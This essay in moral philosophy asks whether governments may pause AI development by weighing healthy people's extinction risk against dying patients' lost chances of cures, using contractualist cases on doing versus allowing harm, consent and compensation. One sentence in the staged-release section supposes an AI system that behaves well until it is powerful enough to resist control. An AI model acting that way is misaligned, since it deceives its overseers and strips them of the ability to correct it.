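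Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, deny that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. James Rachels argues against the distinction by comparing two men who want a young cousin dead, an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones hardly seems better than Smith. Warren Quinn replies that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. Smith and Jones have no justification, so their case can't show whether killing needs a stronger one than letting die. Governments choosing between AI risk and a pause have serious reasons on both sides, so Quinn's distinction would matter to their choice.

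Quinn defends it by asking what it means for a person's body to be their own. If other people could kill the man in the road whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Kamm adds that when others let someone die, he loses only the life he would have had with their help.

A contractualist has to explain why the man has a right not to be killed. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, thinks the explanation must appeal to people's reasons for wanting to live under one principle instead of another. He gave such an explanation of rescue in 1998. Under his Rescue Principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when you could do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice, so anyone walking past a pond has to wade in for a drowning child.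 The principle doesn't demand unlimited sacrifice, because what people have already done in earlier rescues counts.

Derek Parfit argued that Scanlon's theory demands much more than this. In his example, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. White seems to have the stronger complaint, so Grey would have to give up the organ. Scanlon replies that Parfit considers only one transfer and ignores what it would be like to live under a rule requiring such transfers. Everyone has a strong reason to want secure possession of their own organs. White would not get that security either, because he would have to give up the organ as soon as somebody else could gain more from it. The duty to rescue the child in the pond does not have this problem, because the child keeps the full benefit of being alive.

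Scanlon's reply suggests an objection to going ahead with AI. Suppose a principle let companies impose a 5 percent risk of death on everyone whenever doing so would give some patients a 20 percent chance of a cure. After they had used it 14 times, a healthy person would more likely be dead than alive. The patients it saved would also face every later risk, just as White would face the next claim on his organ. So even a patient has some reason to want a stricter principle, although a patient with two years to live has much less reason than a 25-year-old.

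Exposing people to a risk may also wrong them even if no harm results. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* summarizes the philosopher Rahul Kumar's view that you wrong someone by failing to treat them as a person to whom you owe a justification. Kumar's *Risking Future Generations* (2018) uses Scanlon's theory to argue that policies can wrong future people by putting their interests at risk. On this account, if AI companies took a 5 percent risk with everyone's life that they could not justify, they would wrong people even if the systems turned out to be harmless. A government would likewise wrong patients if it paused AI without considering them, even if no cure was on the way.

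Hosein argues that a government's duty to protect its citizens, which strangers don't have, makes both killing them and failing to save them worse, so it doesn't make the two equally serious. A bodyguard fails his employer if he lets someone punch her, but he also fails her if he punches her himself. Hosein borrows an example from Michael Moore in which a father poisons his son for the insurance money and the mother withholds the antidote for the same reason. Both parents had a duty to protect the boy and both are guilty of something terrible, yet the father seems more to blame.

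### Stopping a willing rescuer

If we judge a government only by what it does itself, an AI pause can look like the policy that interferes with people. A government that imposes a pause sends inspectors into data centers and threatens to punish anyone who continues development, whereas a government that lets development go ahead merely fails to stop companies from endangering people.

This gets the healthy person's complaint wrong. A principle that permits the government to stand by also permits the companies to take the risk, so the healthy person can reject it. How much blame the government shares is a separate question. Hosein thinks a state does not become an accomplice just by failing to prevent something, but it does if it encourages a wrongful act or deliberately supplies the means. A government that subsidizes frontier training is therefore more responsible for the danger than one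 that has only failed to pass a law.

It is harder to say whether a pause kills patients or lets them die. In a case by Jeff McMahan, a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net underneath him and runs off to help elsewhere. The man's enemy pulls the net away, and the man hits the ground. The enemy seems to have killed him without touching him. In another of McMahan's cases, your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a poor village, so you phone and tell him not to. Like the enemy, you have actively removed something that would have saved lives, but you seem only to have let the villagers die.

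The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of handling such cases. Matthew Hanser puts them in a third category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is normally no worse than letting someone die, but is worse when the person who takes away the resources the victim needs doesn't own them. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use a third category, between doing and allowing harm. They think people should give up more to avoid removing a net than to provide one, but less than they should give up to avoid killing. McMahan uses no third category. He counts removing aid as merely allowing harm only if you provided the aid yourself and it either still needed more from you or had not yet started to work.

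An AI company that ends its own medical research meets McMahan's conditions because, like the person who phones the accountant, it provided the help it is withdrawing, and that help needs continuing effort. A government that bans the research does not meet them, because the work belongs to somebody else, so on McMahan's view the ban counts as doing harm. Hanser would presumably also consider the ban worse than letting patients die, since the government does not own the laboratories and chips. Patients would therefore have a weaker complaint if every company stopped voluntarily than if a government made them stop, even if the lost cures were the same.

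A patient can build an argument on these cases:

1. AI companies are willing to do work that would give the patient a 20 percent chance of surviving.
2. A pause forces them to stop.
3. Forcing a willing rescuer to stop is as hard to justify to the person in danger as exposing that person to an equal risk of death.
4. The patient's loss of 20 points therefore counts in full, just as a healthy person's loss of five points does.
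5. Twenty points are more than five, so the patient has the stronger complaint.

The companies may care more about revenue than about patients, but they are still rescuers, like a lifeguard who works for the money. The claim that stopping a rescuer is as hard to justify as endangering someone is doubtful. It fits the case of the enemy who pulls the net away from a falling man, but Samuel Rickless suspects that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. If a passerby moved the net to catch five other people, Rickless would say that the passerby merely allowed the first man to die. A government that pauses AI to protect everyone else is more like that passerby than like the enemy.

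In *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, Jessica Flanigan makes a similar argument about drug regulation. According to Anomaly's review of the book, she holds that FDA officials who keep drugs from patients actively kill them. Anomaly replies that building codes and traffic laws also lead to some people dying and others living. He suggests that if everyone has reason in advance to consent to such rules, "killing" is a misleading word for enforcing them.

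An American court rejected a legal version of the argument in 2007. The Abigail Alliance, a group seeking experimental drugs for terminally ill patients, argued among other things that barring access interfered with rescue. The court dismissed this claim, noting that the law bars such drugs on safety grounds until they have passed every phase of testing (FDA Law Blog, 2007). The vote was 8 to 2, and the dissenters insisted that "a right to save one's life" was at stake (SCOTUSblog). The ruling doesn't settle what the government owed the patients morally. But those patients had a better case than patients under an AI pause, because the drugs they wanted already existed and were dangerous mainly to the people who would take them.

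### Driving through a crowd

Even Flanigan accepts limits when a treatment endangers other people. She would regulate antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria, and she would require vaccination. As Anomaly explains her reasoning, nobody has a right to spread lethal infections, just as nobody has a right to celebrate New Year's Eve by firing bullets into the air over central London. This suggests replying to the patient that nobody has a claim to be saved by means that endanger others.

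Suppose a driver is rushing a dying woman to the only hospital, and the street is full of people at a festival. If he drives through the crowd, she has a 20 percent chance of living, but each of 100 pedestrians has a 5 percent chance of being killed. A police officer blocks the road, forcing a willing rescuer to stop. The woman loses as much as the patient loses in an AI pause, yet she can hardly complain that the officer treated her as badly as if he had exposed her to a 20 percent risk of death. So stopping a rescuer is not always as hard to justify as endangering someone.

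Perhaps the officer is right only because driving on would kill five people on average. We can test this by replacing the crowd with a single pedestrian who can't get out of the way. Driving on would then save more lives on average than it would take. Most people would probably still side with the officer, which suggests that even one pedestrian's 5 percent can outweigh the woman's 20 percent.

But endangering others doesn't always cancel a claim to rescue, because every ambulance endangers others. If driving to the hospital has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each pedestrian, an officer who blocks the road does the woman a serious wrong. The strength of the patient's argument for AI development therefore depends on p. If p is five percentage points, development resembles driving through the crowd, but if p is one in a million, it resembles an ordinary ambulance trip and the argument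 is strong again. There is no obvious place to draw the line. Scanlon thinks that moral principles are often only schemas, which specify the kinds of reasons that can justify an exception but require us to judge whether those reasons are sufficient in a given case.

Healthy people also differ from the pedestrians because they may someday need the cure themselves. Charlotte Unruh argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when an act increases somebody's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. She is replying to the worry that almost anything we do will harm someone in the distant future, which would seem to require us to do as little as possible. For a healthy person whose m is 0.5 percent, going ahead adds five points of risk from AI and removes only a tenth of a point of risk from disease. That person's overall risk rises, so Unruh's condition doesn't excuse the companies.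 It would excuse them, at least toward that person, if p were below a tenth of a point.

Patients could also argue that a government becomes responsible for them once it has blocked their means of rescue. Hosein discusses a parallel argument about self-defense. If you tie my hands while someone attacks me, you share responsibility for my injuries, and states do something similar when they restrict how people may protect themselves. He replies that these restrictions wrong nobody because they make each person safer. That reply works for healthy people under a pause but not for dying patients, because the pause makes their prospects worse.

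His other reply is more useful here. Suppose the five people in Driver are drowning because you gave a villain the harpoon that sank their raft. You have an especially strong duty to save them, but you still may not drive over the injured man to do it. Similarly, a government that shares responsibility for a patient's death may owe that patient a great deal, but this doesn't entitle it to let companies put everyone else at risk.

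A patient can have a complaint against a pause even though the cure does not exist yet. Someone who favors a pause might object that the firefighter's net was already in place, whereas AI companies have only a chance of finding a drug. But the patient's complaint is already only 20 percent of a full complaint because the companies may find nothing, and discounting it again for the same reason would count that uncertainty twice. If an arsonist burned down a laboratory that was a year away from a cure for a fatal disease, patients who died of the disease would have a serious complaint against the arsonist, even though the drug never existed. The lack of an existing cure matters more to what the companies owe patients. The companies have promised them nothing and could abandon the research tomorrow without wronging them.

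The case for a pause therefore rests mainly on the danger to others. If that danger makes five percentage points of imposed risk weigh more than 20 points of blocked rescue, as it seems to in the case of the single pedestrian, then pairwise comparison favors the pause at these values of p and c. The cases don't show exactly how much more imposed risk weighs than blocked rescue, and if c were 90 percent, many people would be less sure about the officer.

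### Surgery without asking the patient

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, but his comparison leaves out that surgeons ask their patients before they operate. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation offers by far the best odds. The long lives in Bostrom's calculations may give people a good reason to agree, but that doesn't mean they have agreed. Surgeons sometimes operate on unconscious patients in an emergency because they can't ask them, but AI companies don't have that excuse.

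Living organ donation is a closer comparison than a bypass operation because it puts a healthy person at risk for somebody else's sake. Before transplanting part of a man's liver into his sister, a surgeon needs consent from both of them, and the man's refusal stops the operation even if his sister will die without it. The analogy is imperfect because the surgeon uses the donor's body to save the sister, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a side effect of looking for cures. But running over the man in Driver would also be a side effect, and that doesn't make it any easier to justify.

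A patient who wants AI development to continue can also appeal to medical practice. One patient's refusal of a bypass doesn't prevent another from having one, but under a pause, people who refuse the risks of AI also prevent others from accepting them. Informed consent works well in medicine largely because people can usually choose separately, and nobody can choose separately whether to live in a world with superintelligence.

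Häggström describes a dilemma, from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, about applying informed consent to technologies that affect everyone. If every person has a veto, almost every large project becomes impossible, including many that have made people richer and healthier. If people don't have a veto, Hansson thinks the term "informed consent" is inappropriate, because some of them have to bear the effects without being able to opt out. Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, is a poor fit for engineering on this scale. He still thinks AI companies need democratic approval, partly because their plans would transform work and society even if nothing went catastrophically wrong.

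A pause doesn't have everyone's consent either. Carla, who has two years to live, never agreed to wait. If everyone had a veto, she could veto the pause and Ana could veto going ahead, leaving the government with no permissible option. So some people's lack of consent can't by itself decide between the two policies.

One could object that only the more dangerous policy needs consent, since you don't need your neighbor's permission to leave a machine unbuilt. This brings back the distinction between endangering people and failing to save them. If going ahead needs consent because it imposes a risk, then the risk is the reason against it, and the missing consent is not a further reason. Governments do many things to people without asking each of them. Cato Unbound's *Don't Let Medical Autonomy Become Abandonment* (2017) gives the examples of fluoridating water and banning smoking in public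 places. Presumably fluoridation is acceptable because it is very safe and nearly everyone benefits, which is not true of a policy with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

### What people would agree to

If governments can't get everyone's actual consent, they might ask what people would agree to if they were well informed. On Scanlon's contractualist view, morality depends on the reasons people have to accept or reject principles, not on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that such an agreement is the basis of morality. Showing that Carla would have agreed to a pause when she was healthy therefore doesn't address her reason to reject it now.

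Hypothetical consent also makes it too easy to move from what someone would choose for themselves to what they may choose for others. Scanlon discusses this problem using the example of organs. Suppose you could reasonably give up secure possession of your own organs in return for a claim on other people's, and could just as reasonably refuse. If you would make the trade, it doesn't follow that you may impose it on someone who would refuse, because people also have reason to want to decide such things for themselves. Similarly, if one person would accept a 5 percent risk of death for a chance at a much longer life, it doesn't follow that their neighbor must accept it too.

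The cautious neighbor can use that argument, but so can Carla. She might reasonably prefer the gamble, and a pause takes that decision away from her. Both want to choose for themselves, and the government can't let them both choose.

### What a majority can settle

Häggström would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. He also wants elections with campaigns centered on AI risk and voters who understand the subject, and in 2025 he saw neither. Polls are a poor substitute for such elections. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64 percent of American respondents wanted superintelligence to wait, which is good evidence that many Americans don't want companies to rush. But Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population, and agreeing that superintelligence should wait is different from accepting a five-year pause that might lead to the deaths of particular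 patients. Pollsters would learn more by asking people about both the risk and the cures.

Even a perfectly informed majority could treat a minority unjustly. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points, c is 90 percent, and a healthy person has a 0.5 percent chance of needing the cure. The pause lowers each healthy person's chance of surviving disease by 0.45 points and raises their chance of surviving AI by 0.6 points. Each is better off by 0.15 points, or about one chance in 670, so they vote for the pause. Each diagnosed patient loses a 90 percent chance of living. The vote was fair in that everyone had one ballot, but the patients still have a complaint, because a ballot has the same weight however much the voter stands to lose.

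The same is true of a majority in favor of going ahead. If most people voted for faster AI because they wanted cheaper goods, they would not have answered another person's objection to a 5 percent risk of death.

The number of people affected can still matter to a contractualist. Scanlon now thinks he was wrong to compare each complaint only with the single strongest one against it. He considers a rescuer who can reach either one stranger on a rock or several on another before the tide rises. The lone stranger has to take into account the reasons of everyone on the other rock. One of those reasons balances his own, and the others make it unreasonable for him to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the larger group. Similarly, a patient who objects to an AI pause has to consider what each of eight billion people could lose if development goes ahead. How those people would vote makes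 no difference, because even those willing to take the risk have their lives at stake.

Scanlon's argument works most clearly when everyone has the same thing to lose. To compare 5 percent risks with 20 percent chances of a cure, he would need to know how many such risks balance one such chance, and he has no general account of this. He also thinks that whether a reason counts depends partly on the relationship between the people involved. In Transmitter Room, the company has a reason to schedule repairs at a convenient time because viewers have paid for an uninterrupted match, but that reason no longer counts when Jones is in agony. A healthy person's wish not to die in an AI catastrophe is unlikely to stop counting in this way.

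Voting is most useful when neither side's complaint is clearly stronger, because a majority can then fairly choose between the two policies. Reasonable people disagree about p and c, and a government has to act on some estimate, so both sides have reason to want a fair way to decide. A majority has less authority when one group would lose far more than the other, and dying patients will be a small minority in any election.

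## Policies that leave weaker complaints, and compensation

Governments have options other than a strict pause and going ahead with no new safeguards. Contractualists have reason to look for better versions of each policy, because a complaint is stronger when a change that imposed little burden would have met it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes a rule of this kind from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai: if people could get a similar benefit at a lower level of risk, anyone exposed to the risk can reasonably reject a principle that doesn't require the lower level.

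The same reasoning applies to a pause. Suppose a strict pause leaves a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and deprives a patient of a 20 percent chance of a cure. Exempting medical AI would restore half of that chance and raise the risk to 5.2 percent. The patient can complain that the strict pause lowers their chance of a cure by ten percentage points more than necessary, while a healthy person can complain only that the exemption adds 0.2 percentage points of risk. So the strict pause is unjustifiable, whatever the government thinks about going ahead with AI development.

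The exemption might still not be enough to justify a pause. If going ahead carries a 10 percent risk, the patient's remaining complaint is 10 points and the healthy person's is 4.8. The exemption would have to restore just over three quarters of the lost chance for the healthy person to have the stronger complaint.

| Change | What it alters | Whose complaint it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: exempt medical AI | Lowers c | Patients, including future ones |
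| Pause: fund trials and early access | Adds a separate chance of survival, but can raise c | Dying patients, in part |
| Pause: fix an end date | Limits m | People who would fall ill later |
| Pause: end it on safety evidence | Limits m if tests go well | Patients who can wait for the results |
| Going ahead: spend more on safety | Lowers p | Healthy people |
| Going ahead: release in stages | Lowers p if early failures are survivable | Healthy people |
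| Going ahead: make companies liable | Lowers p somewhat | Healthy people, mainly about smaller accidents |
| Going ahead: share the gains | Adds a benefit to set against the stake | Healthy people, especially poor ones |

### What a medical exemption would save

The value of an exemption depends on how badly medicine needs general-purpose AI. Google has mostly taken the specialized route. Its AlphaFold systems predict protein structures, and its offshoot Isomorphic Labs designs drugs. According to Huxiu's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026), Isomorphic has raised $2.1 billion and planned to start clinical trials of its first drug candidates by the end of 2026. A pause on general-purpose systems could let this work continue.

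OpenAI and Anthropic started with general models and adapted them to biology. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a reasoning model for the life sciences. On genomics tasks, it uses 31 percent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the general-purpose GPT-5.5, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Science, released in June 2026, lets scientists search databases, run code and examine protein structures in one place, and several large drug companies already use it. Anthropic also plans to build a laboratory and look for drugs against neglected diseases itself.

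GPT-Rosalind is an example of why it is hard to write an exemption for medical AI into a pause. Specializing the model made it more efficient, but it still relies on general reasoning ability. A government could let OpenAI keep adapting existing models to medicine while forbidding it to train a more capable general model. Patients would then miss the benefits of the next general model, though they would keep those of specialization. If the exemption also covered new general models with medical uses, companies could train almost any model, and the pause would protect hardly anyone.

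The commercial trend favors general-purpose developers. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, writes that smaller specialist companies have little time to show that they offer something the big AI labs can't build or buy. But a lab can win customers with more money or a more convenient product, so the trend isn't strong evidence that cures depend on the lab's general models.

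Protein structure offers a more direct comparison. In a recent test that recreated the conditions of early protein-prediction contests, frontier models beat the best automated methods of that time. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang disagrees with people who concluded from this that specialized models were obsolete. Ouyang tested whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could work out a protein's shape as a human expert would, and checked for memorization. If Ouyang is right, these models owe much of their skill to the biological data in their training, and a narrow model trained on the same data might do as well. An exemption would then save more cures than the commercial trend suggests.

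Finding a drug also involves judgment about what to try next. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark that tests whether models can interpret experimental results and choose compounds. General reasoning may matter more for these tasks than for predicting a protein's shape. It may matter even more for deciding which biological idea to pursue, and many drugs fail because that decision was wrong.

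This evidence doesn't show what share of future cures an exemption would save. If specialized systems and existing general models could deliver a quarter of the cures that a strict pause would block, c would fall from 20 to 15 percent and patients would still have a strong complaint. If they could deliver three quarters, c would fall to 5 percent, about the same as p.

### Trials, end dates and safety tests

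Early access to experimental drugs can strengthen a patient's complaint against a pause, because it gives her a better chance of receiving the drugs that the pause would prevent. For the patient with two years to live, c was about 1 percent, partly because she had only a one in ten chance of getting into a trial and receiving the drug. If early access raised that chance to one in two, c would rise to about 5 percent.

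Early access would also help her under a pause, by letting her try drugs that companies have already found. Suppose this gives her a 3 percent chance of survival. A pause with early access is then better for her than continued AI development without it, which gives her a 1 percent chance. But she can ask why the government doesn't let AI development continue and provide early access too, which would give her a chance of about 8 percent. Funding for trials raises the same problem. Patients have good reason to want these benefits, but they do little to justify one policy over the other, because a government could offer them under either.

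A fixed end date removes some of the strongest complaints against a long pause, which come from people who would fall ill late in it. Ending a pause after five years instead of ten also roughly halves an average person's chance of dying during it. A fixed end date doesn't help Carla, who will die in the second year, and it could leave healthy people in danger if researchers haven't finished their work by then.

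Tying the end of a pause to evidence avoids that problem. Bostrom models a developer that has a system capable of superintelligence but doesn't know how dangerous it is. The risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work gradually lowers the risk. Each time the risk falls by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

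The average risk at the start is 50 percent. Passing one test lowers the developer's estimate to about 20 percent, even if the system hasn't changed, and passing a second lowers it to about 12 percent. Failing the first test raises the estimate to about 80 percent. The best policy is therefore to release the system fairly soon if it keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, so patients wait a long time only when there is evidence that waiting protects people.

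These tests are too crude to reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and they help only if decision-makers act on the results. They also require a finished system, which the 2025 proposals would stop companies from building, so researchers would have to rely on tests of weaker models.

Other exemptions could make a pause worse for everyone. Bostrom warns that if governments exempt national security, AI work may move into the military, where there is less outside scrutiny and perhaps less competent safety research. The pause would then protect healthy people less, while patients would still lose just as many cures.

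### Making continued development safer and fairer

Safety spending is the simplest way to weaken a healthy person's complaint against going ahead. If it lowered the risk of going ahead from 10 to 7 percent, and a pause would still lower the risk to 5 percent, then p, the difference between the two risks, would fall from five points to two. Patients would lose nothing unless the safety work delayed their cures. But if the same spending also lowered the risk under a pause from 5 to 3.5 percent, p would fall only to 3.5 points.

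Staged release also does little harm to patients if each stage is short. It protects healthy people from dangers that cause small accidents before large ones. It is much less useful against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control.

Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, suggests using liability to make risky industries justifiable to the people they endanger. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it wasn't negligent. Companies can avoid paying by going bankrupt or by moving the dangerous work into a separate firm, so regulators could make them pay into a fund beforehand. Regulators could also require companies to buy bonds that cover the worst case, then refund whatever money the victims don't need.

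These schemes could work well for an AI accident that kills a thousand people. They give little protection against extinction, because once damages exceed everything a company owns, further deaths don't add to its losses. The threat of a lawsuit lowers p mainly when the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also prevent the catastrophe.

Morgan-Knapp also proposes sharing the gains. He thinks a government may allow a risky activity only on terms that leave nobody expecting to lose. For example, a tax on flights could pay for schools or medical care for people like Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path. The benefits go to the same people who bear the risk, so the policy doesn't offset one person's loss with somebody else's gain.

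Suppose regulators value a life at $5 million, the sort of figure that cost-benefit analysts use. A one-in-a-million risk of death then requires a payment of $5. If p is five percentage points, the payment is $250,000 per person, or about $2,000 trillion for everyone in the world, many times annual global output. Even that is probably too little, since few people would accept a one-in-twenty chance of death at the rate they accept for tiny risks. So sharing the gains can justify AI development to healthy people only if p is very small, or if the gains include something like the very long lives that Bostrom imagines.

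### How much care is enough

Contractualists need not accept cost-benefit analysis as the measure of reasonable care. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating 2018) describes three standards in American law. Under the cost-benefit standard, a company stops adding precautions when another dollar of safety would prevent less than a dollar of harm. The feasibility standard requires it to continue until more precautions would threaten the long-term health of the activity. The safe-level standard, the strictest, requires companies to remove every significant risk whatever the cost, as with pesticide residues in food.

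A 5 percent chance of killing everyone fails the safe-level standard, so AI companies would have to stop. The feasibility standard would let them continue if they took every precaution that wouldn't destroy the industry. Those precautions might even include a pause, since the industry could survive a five-year delay.

Keating defends the stricter standards partly by appealing to the separateness of persons. He also argues that avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits, because death, disability and disease take away basic abilities, while few benefits add as much to them. This argument is persuasive when safety costs companies money, but less so against the complaint of a dying patient, who also wants to avoid death and disease. A standard that gives no weight to the burdens of safety would also give no weight to that patient's complaint.

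Morgan-Knapp's rule has a similar problem. It protects anyone who can expect to lose from a risky activity, such as a homeowner who earns nothing from nearby gas drilling but may end up with polluted water. Applied to AI development, the rule protects Ana. But Carla can expect to lose from a pause, and protecting her too could bring back the deadlock that results when everyone has a veto. To favor the pause, Morgan-Knapp would need a reason to treat a world without the new technology as the starting point, and Carla could reasonably reject that.

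Uncertainty makes precaution harder to apply. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that governments should act against serious threats without waiting for proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the version found in international law to AI's existential threat. The principle forbids nearly everything if it is read too broadly. Morgan-Knapp jokes that if you go to sleep, you could miss a telemarketer's call, and the telemarketer could then go home early and be struck by lightning. His own rule avoids this problem by using expected gains and losses, but a government needs an estimate of p to apply it, and experts can't agree on one.

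Applying Cai's rule takes less information. If a safety test is cheap, delays cures by a week and clearly makes a catastrophe less likely, a company should run it whether the danger is 1 percent or 50. But the rule applies only when people could get a similar benefit at lower risk, and a five-year pause doesn't offer a dying patient a similar benefit. The rule can therefore show that companies are taking too little care without showing that they should stop.

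### Paying the people who lose

Some people are harmed even when others take reasonable care, and many contractualists think these victims are owed something. Endörfer reports Kumar's view that even Jeb could accept air travel if the rules require due care and give anyone hurt a claim to compensation. The payment isn't a penalty, because the airline hasn't wronged Jeb. Cai goes further and would allow people to impose a risk only if they guarantee enough compensation to reduce the victims' harm to a reasonable level.

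Endörfer agrees that victims should have such a guarantee but doubts that ex ante contractualists can explain why. In his version of the case, Jeb loses his left arm to debris. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a comparable injury, so about ten will be injured. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate a victim. The government could pay each victim that sum, or pay everybody 50 cents beforehand and nothing afterward. Before the accident, both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, everyone would expect to gain more from it than from the promise of $500,000. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that the dollar he already received was his compensation.

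An ex ante contractualist can reply that people are cautious and would prefer the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten victims would cost about $5 million, so whoever funded the advance payments could reasonably object. But a few dollars per person would probably be enough, and then no contributor would have to pay much.

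Another reply appeals to the duty to help people in need. Someone who finds Jeb in his field has to help him, whatever he received earlier. Endörfer thinks this reply faces a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is left without a prosthesis or a way to earn a living. If it covers the full $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view is no longer less restrictive.

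Frick's decomposition test gives ex ante contractualists a reason to accept the generous duty, because after the accident they have to justify a refusal to Jeb as he is now. Accepting it would remove their advantage over the ex post view only for injuries that money can repair. If debris killed Jeb, no payment could compensate him. Endörfer accepts that ex post contractualists may then have to ban flights over Jeb's land, while the ex ante view would still allow them. Endörfer's objection is therefore weakest for deaths, which matter most in the choice between AI risk and a pause.

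### When nobody is left to pay

*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* argues that compensation can correct an unfair risk when the harm is reversible but necessarily fails when it is irreversible, so society then has a collective responsibility to regulate fairly beforehand. Extinction is the extreme case, because no company would be left to pay and no victim or heir to receive the money. The government could pay people in advance, but whatever they hadn't spent before extinction would be useless to them.

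A patient's death during a pause is irreversible too, but the patient is alive when the pause begins, and the government and usually the patient's family will still exist afterward, so compensation is possible. At $5 million a life, a patient who loses a 1 percent chance of survival should get $50,000. If everyone who will die during a five-year pause had lost that chance, the total would be about $15 trillion. That is roughly $1,900 for each person alive, far less than the $250,000 the protection is worth to a healthy person at the same price when p is five points. If c is 20 percent, each patient should get $1 million and the total rises to about $310 trillion, which governments couldn't pay. Full compensation is therefore realistic only when patients' complaints are already fairly weak.

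Even $1 million might not satisfy Carla. The philosopher Robert Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than if the act had never happened, and money can't do that for someone with two years to live. Spending it on better care or leaving it to her children would answer part of her complaint. Early access to a drug already in trials would come closer to replacing what she lost, because it would give her another chance to live.
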